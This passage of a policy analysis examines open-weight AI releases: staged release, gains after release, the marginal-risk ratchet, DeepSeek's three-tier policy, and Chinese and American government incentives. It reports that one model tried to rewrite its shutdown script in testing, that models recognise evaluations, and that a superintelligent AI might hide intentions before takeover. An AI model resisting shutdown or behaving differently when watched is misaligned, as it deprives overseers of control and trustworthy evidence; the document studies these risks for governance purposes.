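A staged release lets a developer watch for misuse while the model can still be withdrawn. But users of a monitored service have reason to avoid misuse, and they cannot modify the model as freely as a downloaded copy, so the developer may see only part of the danger. Thinking Machines has not yet specified what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or how to measure readiness. Until it does, two people could follow the same plan and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

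### Abilities gained after release

A developer can test a model only with the training methods it knows about, but people will keep the weights and try methods discovered later. Meta published its largest Llama 3 model in July 2024. By February 2025, researchers had found that about 1,000 worked examples could teach an ordinary language model to reason through problems at length. Anyone who had kept the Llama weights could then use this method, which Meta could not have tested before release.

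People may add a dangerous ability to a model without intending any harm. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains gpt-oss for its own research and then publishes the result. OpenAI excluded this case from its study, which assumed an attacker with fewer resources. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) recommends that before testing, developers describe the people they are worried about, including their skills, knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and available time. This would at least make clear whom a reassuring result does not cover.

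How much others can improve a model depends partly on how well its developer has already trained it. Wallace and colleagues made gpt-oss only slightly better at hacking, apparently because OpenAI had already trained it extensively to use tools. Its remaining failures came mostly from general weaknesses such as giving up too early and managing time badly. This is some evidence that familiar methods add little to a well-trained model, but it doesn't show how much methods not yet invented could add.

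A developer has to leave a margin below the danger threshold to allow for gains made after release. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60, a company publishes one that scores 52, and new methods raise its score by 4 points a year. The model becomes dangerous in two years, or in one year if the gains are twice as fast. Nobody has a reliable way to predict this rate, and people may use the weights for much longer than two years.

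Z.ai and Concordia AI want developers to test again after any material change to a model's training, tools or way of release. Retesting can keep developers from publishing a new version that is too dangerous, but if they discover that an already published model has become too dangerous, they can only help society defend itself. There are also far too many altered models to check them all. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies the cost of retraining as a particular obstacle to testing thousands of models for what attackers could do with them.

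If developers stop publishing stronger models, outsiders can still improve the last ones released. But a company can use the same new methods to improve a stronger model it has withheld, so the gap between open and withheld models may not shrink.

### The marginal-risk ratchet

OpenAI and Thinking Machines asked how much their models would add to the danger from models already available. Each release then becomes part of the baseline for judging the next, so the danger can rise past a level that nobody would have accepted at the start.

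A rule that limits how much each release can improve on the best public model can still let through models that are too dangerous. Suppose again that models become too dangerous at a score of 60, and that the best open model scores 48. Every developer publishes a model only if it scores no more than 3 points higher than the best one already public. Releases at 51, 54, 57, 60 and 63 would all pass, even though the fourth reaches the danger line and the fifth goes beyond it. Small increases are also hard to measure. Some of OpenAI's tests had margins of error several points wide, so a model slightly more dangerous than its predecessor might not get a noticeably different score.

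OpenAI's standard for comparison changed while it was still testing gpt-oss. It first compared the model mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss was generally better. Then Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out. They did well enough on the biology tests for OpenAI to conclude that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do, even though gpt-oss itself had not become safer.

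The standard had moved much further by the time Thinking Machines published Inkling. These are the two models' scores on tests of general ability:

| Test | gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | Inkling, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (difficult academic questions), without tools | 14.9% | 29.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 19.0% | 46.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 62.4% | 77.6% |

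The two companies ran the tests under different conditions, and neither test measures danger directly. But both judged that their models added little to what was already public, even though Inkling was much more capable than gpt-oss. Earlier open models can also help developers build later ones. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), Thinking Machines trained Inkling partly on data generated by open models, including Kimi K2.5.

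A fixed limit on total risk would stop small increases from adding up to an intolerable level. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommended setting a stable level of tolerable risk before measuring what each model adds, to avoid a "boiling frog" scenario. Better defences could also keep the added risk low as models improve. OpenAI applied a fixed limit to gpt-oss by testing whether the model reached High capability, as well as whether it was better than other open models. Wallace and colleagues warned that without attention to total risk, a series of open releases could gradually reach High or Critical. They also expected even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

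Z.ai and Concordia AI likewise combine fixed red lines with regular reviews of how far capabilities have risen. However, they recommend lighter testing for models well below the closed frontier. As the frontier rises, a model of a given ability falls further behind it and qualifies for less testing, even if it is no less dangerous. The red lines would help only if the lighter tests could show that a model had crossed one.

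The ratchet lets open models keep improving, but a strict version of the rule would block the release that would do most to check power. A developer that built an open model as good as the best closed one would have to withhold it, because it would add a great deal to what was publicly available. If the frontier advanced in larger steps than the rule allowed, open models would fall further behind even as they improved.

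### Errors in both directions

A developer could publish dangerous weights by mistake for several reasons. Its researchers might have too little data, or be worse at retraining the model than later attackers. OpenAI admitted that its cybersecurity training included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and that someone might make gpt-oss more capable by restoring the dangerous documents OpenAI had filtered from the training data. Another reason is that test results may not predict how a model behaves elsewhere, because frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, according to Z.ai and Concordia AI.

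Developers could also overestimate a model's danger and keep harmless weights private. Most of OpenAI's biology tests asked about difficult laboratory steps, but a model that answers such questions well may still be unable to guide a beginner through the work. OpenAI's simulated attackers also had training methods and expert data that few real attackers could match. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model that could do very little by current standards, because it feared misuse.

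Better tests would reduce both kinds of error, but may not settle the hardest cases. Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately funded state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. The company warned that it might soon be difficult or impossible to rule out that a model had reached the next threshold.

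When tests are inconclusive, the decision depends on who has to prove what. Özcan and colleagues would have developers publish a model only when there is credible evidence that they can effectively reduce its risks. An unclear result would therefore keep the weights private, though it would not under Ben Brooks's standard. As models approach the thresholds in developers' safety frameworks, developers that follow those frameworks will probably withhold more of them, including some that would have been safe to publish.

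A developer that withholds a model for fear of misuse can still publish it later. Being able to publish later helps less if the model gives its holder a lead over everyone else. By the time better tests show that the weights were safe to publish, the holder may already have used its lead to gain power that a late release cannot undo.

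## Open developers outside the large American laboratories

During 2026, several capable developers outside the large American laboratories began to limit what they published. In December, the Chinese company DeepSeek set conditions for publishing its strongest models, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports. These limits weaken one objection to the argument that open weights cannot check concentrated power at the highest level of capability. A safety framework applies only to the company that adopts it, and the objection holds that these developers have promised nothing, so one of them will eventually publish what the others withhold. That would make the argument's fourth premise false. The objection was close to the truth until late 2025.

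### The developers and their promises

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies, including NVIDIA, South Korea's Naver and the Emirati company G42. It does not cover DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral, the leading French developer of open models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* compared eight companies in November 2025. It named a framework for each of the five American companies but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

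Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu, both signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, and Z.ai was the only Chinese company to do so, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). But the commitments are general and do not forbid companies from publishing weights.

Public risk assessments were also rare. In *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, an article on Chinese developers, Antipov (2026) reported that only nine of 857 releases (about 1%) had one before launch. Many of the releases may have been small models that hardly needed one.

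By early December 2026, the main independent developers had taken these positions:

| Developer | Recent model | Position on dangerous weights |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro-0813 | Three-tier release policy, posted December 3, 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Aims not to extend the frontier of hacking ability with open weights |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Signed at Seoul; recommends a lower danger line for open models |
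| Alibaba | Qwen4-35B-A3B, December 2026 | Has announced measures to reduce its advanced models' hacking ability |
| Tencent | Hy4, November 2026 | Trained the model on defensive cybersecurity material only |
| MiniMax | M4, December 2026 | Not among the companies on METR's list |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling, July 2026 | Proposes releasing dangerous models in stages, but has set no criteria for each stage |

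Alibaba's entry is a small model, with 35 billion weights, judging by its name, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do with its best model. Thinking Machines is American but much smaller than OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba mostly propose to change their models so that they can still publish them. For example, Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) reported on November 4 that Tencent had limited the cybersecurity training of its Hy4 model to defensive content. Tencent left out material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and probing them for weaknesses, but trained the model to find software flaws and help repair them, according to InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026). Tencent's own testers found no sign of a heightened hacking risk and found that Hy4 could not make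 harmful biological experiments much easier. Tencent said it would publish the weights later, with a report on the tests.

Tencent's distinction between attack and defence is hard to maintain, because an attacker also has to find a flaw before exploiting it. Anyone with the weights can train the model on the missing material, so removing it makes misuse harder but not impossible.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

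When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model was close to the public frontier and the company had not signed the Seoul commitments. The release was therefore good evidence for the reply.

Moonshot was more cautious with the next version. On October 24 it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in the 3-trillion-weight class, and said it would publish the weights by November 4. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company had removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the practice tasks it used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Moonshot kept the general coding material. Even with this filtering, the model was the best open model in Raschka's December comparison.

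Moonshot also stated a general aim "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If "absolute frontier" means the best model of any kind, Moonshot could publish a model that matched the best closed one at hacking. If the developer of the best closed model uses it only internally, Moonshot cannot know where that frontier is and would in practice have to compare its models with those that outsiders can test. The aim also covers only hacking, so Moonshot could follow it and still publish a model that was dangerous in biology.

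GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in stages in August, led to a more direct dispute. In late September Anthropic argued in a report that GLM-5.3 posed a major cyberattack risk because anyone could download and modify it, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

Z.ai had already done much of what supporters of staged release recommend, so the dispute shows that a staged release may not satisfy critics if it ends with publishing the weights. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the dispute because GLM-5.3 competes with its own models. Its report is also hard to reconcile with its objection to the June order against Fable 5, which was based on marginal risk. By that standard, the danger of GLM-5.3 depends on how much risk it added beyond that of Kimi K3 and other open models. However, Z.ai cannot repair downloaded copies of GLM-5.3 the way Anthropic repaired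 Fable 5.

Z.ai accepts part of Anthropic's case, since the framework it published with Concordia AI sets a lower danger threshold for open models. The two companies disagree about whether GLM-5.3 was below that threshold.

The same article quoted Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, who thought the clearest argument for open models was that they prevent a mass concentration of power. GLM-5.3 shows the difficulty with this argument. If it is as good at hacking as Anthropic claims, it is more useful to people resisting a powerful opponent but also more dangerous in the hands of criminals.

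### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

On the evening of December 3, DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk, the risk of very large-scale harm. The company restated its commitment to open weights and presented the policy as a way to manage the risks of publishing them while keeping the benefits. The document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by the next day, though users had saved copies, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). The Chinese news site gave no reason for the removal. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), published after the removal, still treats the policy as in force, but the policy's status is less certain than that of a framework a company keeps on its website.

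DeepSeek can release a model by hosting it on its website and API or by publishing the weights, usually under the permissive MIT licence. DeepSeek approves each separately, so it might approve a model for hosting but refuse to publish its weights. Customers would still have an alternative to American companies, but they would depend on DeepSeek much as Anthropic's customers depend on Anthropic.

DeepSeek then considers four areas of risk:

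- Cyberattacks, particularly the ability to carry them out on a large scale.
- Chemical and biological risks, where a model might make it easier to design, develop, obtain or use a weapon.
- Harmful manipulation, which includes persuading or deceiving large populations or people who make important decisions.
- Loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model.

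The last area includes models that copy or improve themselves, seek power, resist changes to their goals, or create and improve other AI systems on their own, according to 赵 (2026) in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*. A model that could automate much of AI research would therefore come under the policy even if it were no help to a terrorist. Greenblatt wanted developers to withhold models of roughly this kind.

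In each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The second question matters because a model that can deceive people may rarely try to. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes this distinction as part of DeepSeek's view that risk depends on a model's tendencies, resources and where people run it, as well as its abilities.

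#### Tests without hosted safeguards

Before publishing any weights, DeepSeek has to repeat the tests in all four areas with the filters on its servers switched off, because a model can behave worse without safeguards. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate one of its models, V4-Pro-0813, and Concordia AI published the results on November 25. In one test, the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% of the time with them.

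A developer that tested only the hosted version would have seen less than a third of this behaviour, which shows that a hosted model's test results can be a poor guide to how the same model will behave after download. The result does not mean that V4-Pro-0813 could escape human control, since trying to change a script in a test is far easier than evading a company's staff and security systems.

Testing a model with its external filters off is less demanding than the malicious fine-tuning OpenAI used for gpt-oss, because the model keeps any safety training it was given. DeepSeek says it will prioritize safeguards that remain effective after release, but the published accounts of its policy do not describe a test in which its researchers retrain the model as an attacker might.

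#### The three tiers

DeepSeek next compares the model with others and assigns it a tier in each area of risk. Its overall ranking does not count, because a model that is mediocre in general may still be the best in the world at one dangerous task. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, gives the fullest account of the tiers:

| Tier | The model's level in an area of risk | Conditions for publishing the weights |
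|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without hosted filters, possible staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | No publication unless a red-line analysis finds a safety margin and DeepSeek documents it; the ethics committee must also approve |

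A model can be in tier L1 for biology and L3 for hacking. Anyone who downloads the weights gets all of the model's abilities, so DeepSeek has to satisfy the conditions for the highest tier the model falls in. When the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek's options include removing the dangerous ability and assessing the model again, pausing the release, and substituting another version, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

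The five red lines across the four areas mark levels of risk that DeepSeek does not want a release to reach. They follow version 2.0 of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a different document from the one Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai. Each line takes account of the setting in which people would use the model, the source of the threat, and the ability that would make the harm possible. A model's score on a hacking test is therefore only part of the analysis. The same score might matter more if criminals could run the model cheaply against poorly defended hospitals than if only a few companies could afford to run it.

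DeepSeek combines the test results with an account of how each harm might happen, then records how severe and likely the harm is and how uncertain the estimate is. It also records how much the model adds to existing risk and how much it contributes to cumulative risk. Tracking cumulative risk could help DeepSeek notice when a series of small increases has become dangerous. But the company relies on expert judgment and sets no numerical limits, so an outsider cannot work out in advance how large a safety margin it would require.

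#### The ethics committee

DeepSeek's Artificial Intelligence Science and Technology Ethics Committee must approve any model in L2 or L3 before the company publishes it. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* adds that the committee can invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek also requires the teams that evaluate safety to be independent of those that manage releases.

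As at the American companies, the company itself decides whether to release a model. The committee can refuse a release that the product team wants, but its members all work for the company, which benefits from publishing popular models. 刘 doubts whether companies will strictly keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

DeepSeek promises that the model card for each release will state which risks the company assessed, summarise the results, including those of outside evaluators, and explain why it decided to publish. It does not promise to publish its full analysis of a top-tier model's safety margin, so outsiders might not be able to check whether its reason for publishing was good.

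### What L3 leaves out

The boundary between L2 and L3 depends on which closed models DeepSeek uses for comparison. 赵 describes these as the world's leading models available through controlled interfaces, and *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* describes them as closed models accessible through an API. This excludes models that a company keeps for its own staff, which DeepSeek could not test anyway. Models offered only to selected partners, such as Mythos 5, are a harder case, because DeepSeek might have to rely on the scores their developers chose to publish.

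Suppose the best open model scores 70 on hacking, the best closed model available to customers scores 80, and an American company has an internal model that scores 95. A new DeepSeek model would be in L1 if it scored 68, L2 if it scored 75, and L3 if it scored 82. At 82, it would face DeepSeek's strictest conditions even though it was 13 points behind the American company's internal model.

If the American company then started selling access to its internal model, the boundary of L3 would rise to 95, and the DeepSeek model that scored 82 would move down to L2. DeepSeek would still have to do a red-line analysis, but there would no longer be a presumption against publishing the model. An American company's commercial release could thus make it easier for a Chinese company to publish weights.

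The reverse is more worrying for anyone who hopes that open models will check power. If American companies keep their strongest new models for internal use, the boundary stays at 80 while the internal frontier keeps rising. If that frontier reaches 110, the strongest model that DeepSeek could publish without reaching L3 would be about 30 points behind it, instead of 15. Any open model that matched the internal ones would be deep in L3. DeepSeek could publish it only by showing that it was still safely short of every red line, and a model that good at hacking might well fail that test.

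L1 has a different problem because DeepSeek requires no red-line analysis there. If another developer published a model past one of DeepSeek's red lines, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would fall into L1 even if it was past the red line too. The ordinary safety assessment might still stop the release. DeepSeek's conditions become lighter automatically when a competitor publishes a stronger open model, whereas the American companies have to choose to use their clauses on relaxing safeguards.

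DeepSeek's policy therefore combines a limit that moves with other companies' models and one based on danger. The tiers determine how closely DeepSeek examines a model, and for L2 and L3 models, the red lines help determine whether DeepSeek can publish them. While models remain far below the red lines, open models can keep improving along with closed ones. Once models approach the red lines, the policy becomes much more like a fixed ceiling.

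### How much of the reply survives

Some independent developers have begun to indicate limits on what they would release. DeepSeek has described the models it would refuse to publish, and Moonshot has stated an aim that would rule out some releases. But the argument that independent developers will publish what the large laboratories withhold requires only one developer willing to do so.

Suppose that five developers could each build a decisive model and that each, deciding independently, had an 80% chance of withholding it. The chance that all five would withhold it would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Even at 95% each, there would be about a 23% chance that at least one would publish. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) describes a diverse group of Chinese developers of open models, so there may be more than five such developers.

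But their decisions are unlikely to be independent. If all five always made the same choice, the chance of all withholding in the first example would be 80%, the same as for one developer. DeepSeek and Z.ai have worked with Concordia AI, and within six weeks in the autumn Moonshot, Tencent and DeepSeek all announced limits of some kind. Chinese developers also answer to the same government. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. The analysts in Shen (2026), *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, warned in July that tighter rules might be imminent. A government order could change every Chinese developer's decision at once, though it would not bind Mistral or Thinking Machines.

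The reply also assumes that an independent developer can build a decisive model in time. Independent developers trail the best closed models, partly because they have fewer advanced chips. By the time DeepSeek could match today's strongest internal model, American companies might be selling something better, and DeepSeek could publish its own model as L2. The public would then have a much more capable open model, but the company with the original lead would have gone months without an open competitor.

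The reply is still persuasive for less capable models. DeepSeek's policy allows it to regularly publish models slightly behind the best hosted ones, and Moonshot did so in the same autumn that it announced its limits. A developer that adopted neither company's rules could go further. But both companies have set their limits, at least for hacking, close to the capability of the best closed models available to the public. A model that could check whoever holds a much stronger internal model would have to be well above those limits.

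## Why governments and companies might keep publishing dangerous weights

DeepSeek and Moonshot wrote their own limits on publication and can rewrite them, as Meta did with its framework. How long the limits last will depend largely on what companies and governments gain from open weights. Most of the gains come from models that are good, cheap and widely used, which a model can be without being dangerous. But some gains increase with a model's abilities, including its harmful abilities.

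### What companies gain

The developer of the world's fifth-best model has trouble selling access to it. Customers who need the best model buy it from the leader, and customers who want a cheap one won't pay much. The developer therefore gives up little income by publishing the weights, and it may win users, attention and some hosting business. Publishing also puts price pressure on the leaders. Alderson reports that hosting companies generally charge less than 10% of frontier prices to run open models, and expects a huge number of customers would switch if the leading laboratories suddenly raised their prices fivefold.

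If the threshold for dangerous capability stays fixed while the best models improve, every developer that keeps improving will eventually cross it. Most will cross it while still behind the leaders, with models that are dangerous but still hard to sell, so they will have the same commercial reason to publish as before.

Most of the harm from publishing dangerous weights falls on other people, so it may not deter the developer. Suppose that publishing a model would earn its developer $300 million a year and cause $10 billion a year in expected damage from hacking. If courts made the developer pay for 1% of the damage, it would owe $100 million and still profit from publishing. At 5%, it would owe $500 million and do better to keep the weights private. Liability for a small share of the harm can therefore stop a release, but only if courts can make the developer pay. The liability proposals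 in several American states would do little to deter a Chinese company with few assets in the United States.

Companies that sell chips or cloud computing gain when models are free, as Greenblatt pointed out. A customer with $100 to spend on AI might pay $60 for the model and $40 for the computing power to run it. If the model were free, the customer could buy two and a half times as much computing power. Chip sellers therefore have good reason to oppose restrictions on open weights, as NVIDIA did in the July letter. They have less reason to publish a dangerous model themselves, because they gain most from large models that many people use, whether or not those models are dangerous. They would also lose a lot if a disaster led governments to restrict AI, and their customers include the closed laboratories.

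Open release also makes a developer better known. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.6 requires any company with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name prominently in its product. Open release can help with hiring too, since many researchers like outsiders to see and use their work.

Developers can gain prestige from the same abilities that make a model dangerous. *从技术变革到全球治理* (Zhou Li, 2026), an essay for a Chinese reading society, celebrates the success of China's open models. It cites GLM-5.3's score of 84.5 on part of CyberGym, a test of finding software vulnerabilities, which put it ahead of Mythos 5, a model Anthropic had restricted to selected partners. As long as admirers treat a high hacking score as a national success, that prestige can reward a developer for publishing a model that another company would withhold. Even so,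 Moonshot and Tencent both chose to make their autumn models worse at hacking.

### When a company takes the lead

A company has less reason to publish its model as the model approaches the frontier, because the company then has a product to sell. Meta kept its best models closed in 2026 and gave away an older one. Alderson also sees licences tightening. Mistral, for example, has put conditions on commercial use of some models, although DeepSeek has made its terms more permissive.

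Google and OpenAI signed the July letter, but they still depend on selling access to closed models, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* points out. Investors valued Anthropic, which has the same business model, at $965 billion in May 2026. A company that published the best model in the world would give up much of such a business. The companies most able to build a decisive model therefore have the strongest commercial reasons to keep its weights private, even if they don't consider it dangerous.

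An exception would be a leading developer that makes its money elsewhere, such as from advertising or chips. It might give up model sales to weaken its competitors. But a model that gave its owner a decisive advantage would be worth far more than ordinary sales, so even this company would have a strong reason to keep it private.

Alderson speculates that rising costs could leave only a few Chinese developers, or that the state might merge them into one or two "superlabs", as it did with the country's train makers. Fewer companies could then publish weights that the others withheld. If each developer independently had an 80% chance of withholding a decisive model, the chance that all would do so would be 33% with five developers and 64% with two.

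### What governments gain

Governments may want foreigners to use their country's models, because people who build products on a model get used to its tools and may later buy related services. China's government also has a diplomatic reason. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan, 2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, cites World Bank figures that put 87% of large models and 91% of AI venture capital in a few developed countries. A government that offers free models abroad can say it is reducing this imbalance. China's commerce ministry has promised to ease technology exports for joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which began work in Shanghai in 2026.

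Free models also make it harder for a rival country to build a monopoly. Zhou describes Europeans adopting a range of AI systems, including Chinese open models, to reduce their dependence on American suppliers. The June order against Fable 5 gave them another reason to do so.

China also has a shortage of advanced chips. A developer with enough chips to serve 10 million people can't host a model for 100 million, but if it publishes the weights, other companies can serve the remaining 90 million on their own machines. Open release lets Chinese developers reach foreign users despite American export controls. According to Astral Codex Ten, people who download an open model can use it but can't improve on it the way a frontier laboratory could, so releasing the weights need not help those users build a better model.

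These reasons give a government little cause to publish a decisive model. Models well below that level are good enough to win foreign users. The shortage of chips becomes a reason for secrecy, because published weights are most useful to whoever has the most computing power. If China published its strongest model, American companies could run far more copies of it than Chinese ones could.

The wish to break a monopoly might last longer. A government that believed its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might publish its own best model so that other countries could resist. But it could usually share the model secretly with its allies, without giving it to the rival or to criminals. Publishing would make sense mainly if the government expected to lose its own access or had no other way to reach enough allies in time.

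There are also reasons to keep weights secret as models become more dangerous. Criminals can use published weights against the country that produced them. An army that uses a model to find flaws in an enemy's software loses part of its advantage if the enemy can download the same model and fix the flaws first.

### China's draft export controls

Chinese officials have considered restricting exports of the country's best AI models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks that began in June 2026 and involved the commerce ministry, the state planning agency and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models for domestic use only. RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026) cites a July Reuters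 report that the restrictions might cover open-weight models as well as closed ones. Officials also said they might make stealing or leaking proprietary AI technology a national security offence.

The draft that followed was much milder towards open models. On October 16, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export-control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. The banned technologies include AI that generates and mutates malicious code. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also lists, among the banned technologies, the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve national defence. AI-assisted searches for software vulnerabilities would need a licence.

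The commerce ministry explained the treatment of different kinds of export in a question-and-answer statement the same day:

| Activity | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Using technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | Outside the controls |
| Releasing AI technology as open source | Automatic licence or similar easy procedure |
| Serving foreigners through an API, website or app | Not an export of the model's technology |
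| Deploying a restricted model abroad on the company's own cloud | Automatic licence available |
| Deploying a restricted model elsewhere abroad | Subject to export controls |

The exemption for open-source technology covers only what is already public. A company that wants to publish something new in a restricted category would still need a licence, though the ministry promises that companies could generally export as soon as they filed the paperwork. It presents this as a way to encourage open source. But officials would also learn from the filings what a company was about to publish, and they could later make the licence harder to get.

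A temporary registration rule took effect on the day of the announcement. By October 22, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that the same account told AI companies they could carry on with their commercial plans "as usual". *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) stresses that foreigners could already use DeepSeek's models, and that the new controls concern transfers of the underlying technology. The registrations are good evidence that officials want open releases to continue, at least for models like those DeepSeek and MiniMax already publish.

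It is harder to predict which models the ministries would consider too dangerous to publish. Companies cannot get a licence to export a banned technology, so the bans presumably apply to open releases too. A model that could write and alter malware by itself might then be illegal to publish, while one that only found vulnerabilities could be published almost immediately. But a model that is good at one of these tasks will often be good at the other, so officials would have to decide which category it belonged in.

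The draft would do little about models that are already out, such as GLM-5.3. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the model's weights were available for download when the ministries proposed the controls. The exemption for public technology would probably cover GLM-5.3 even if the ministries thought it was dangerously good at hacking.

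The ministries also promise to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. An executive at a solar company told Global Times that the policy would fully open up mature technologies while protecting advanced ones. Applied to AI, the policy would let open models keep improving at some distance behind the best Chinese ones. However, the ministry says it also aims to prevent misuse, and a model able to attack power grids would still be dangerous once it was no longer advanced.

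### The *Qiushi* essay

A month after the draft appeared, Qing Yuan warned of a much greater danger than misuse. The essay, dated November 16, says frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It warns that during an "intelligence explosion", when AI's abilities grow rapidly, the models might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*.

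Qing blames criminals for using open-source tools to mass-produce false content, and reports that flaws in widely used open-source models harmed businesses in dozens of countries in 2026. But Qing complains that geopolitical rivalry has obstructed cooperation on open-source sharing. The essay's remedies include developing safety tools faster and sharing them as open source. Qing also wants "safety red lines", but does not define them or propose to stop companies from publishing weights.

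jacquesthibs cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that it does not call for slower development. The export draft is better evidence of what Chinese officials want now. The ministries consulted major companies before proposing it, and exporters already have to register under the temporary rule. The essay is more useful as a sign of what might change their minds. If officials came to believe that a model could escape human control, they would have good reason to forbid publication, because nobody could recall the weights.

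That fear would also be a reason to restrict models kept inside companies, and Qing does not propose that either. Chinese officials might respond by requiring better safeguards for every model while still allowing most open releases. DeepSeek's December policy is closer to this approach, since it covers loss of control but keeps open weights as the company's norm. For now, the evidence suggests that the government wants open models to spread under a procedure that would let it stop a particularly dangerous one.

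### What American officials want

American officials have also supported open models without committing to publish dangerous ones. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration promised a supportive environment for open models, partly because they might become global standards in business and research. It left developers to decide whether to publish their models.

By the summer of 2026, much of the concern was about Chinese models. Astral Codex Ten reported in August that parts of the Trump administration leaned against open weights because they were suspicious of China, but had not explicitly asked for a full ban. This objection is about who made the models, but an American open model with the same hacking ability would be just as useful to a criminal.

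If the government kept Chinese models out of American businesses, American developers would gain customers for their own open models. But *China won’t stop its AI from going global* points out that Chinese models have won users abroad by being cheap and easy to customise. An American replacement could be both without being anywhere near dangerous enough to withhold.

The June order is better evidence of how American officials treat a model they consider dangerous. Khawam notes that the order applied to foreigners even inside the United States. Officials who would not let foreigners use a model on Anthropic's servers would hardly want them to download it.

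The government may also acquire a financial interest in closed models. Zhou writes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has encouraged leading AI companies to discuss putting about 5% of their shares into a vehicle chosen by the government. If that happened, an open model that took customers from those companies would reduce the value of the government's shares.

Although the two governments mistrust each other's models, both want foreigners to use their own country's ordinary models, and both have proposed or imposed controls on the abilities they fear most. Competition between them will probably keep open models improving, but it is unlikely to make either government encourage the publication of a model that could overpower it.

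### A ban after the first attack

Scott Alexander predicts in Astral Codex Ten that governments will tolerate open weights until a serious attack and then ban them. Citing the September 11 attacks, COVID-19 and the Hugging Face break-in, Alexander argues that the public resists even small sacrifices to prevent a disaster but is eager to act after one. Campaigning for an early ban would therefore use up political support and still fail. Alexander makes an exception for superintelligent AI, which might hide its intentions until it was ready to take over and so give no useful warning.

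Alexander thinks the trigger could be hacks that cause billions of dollars in damage, or an AI-assisted anthrax attack that kills two people. Most bioterrorists are incompetent, and the median attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. Alexander expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, so a small one should come before a catastrophic one. Even if no small attack comes first, Alexander expects hacking to alarm governments enough to act.

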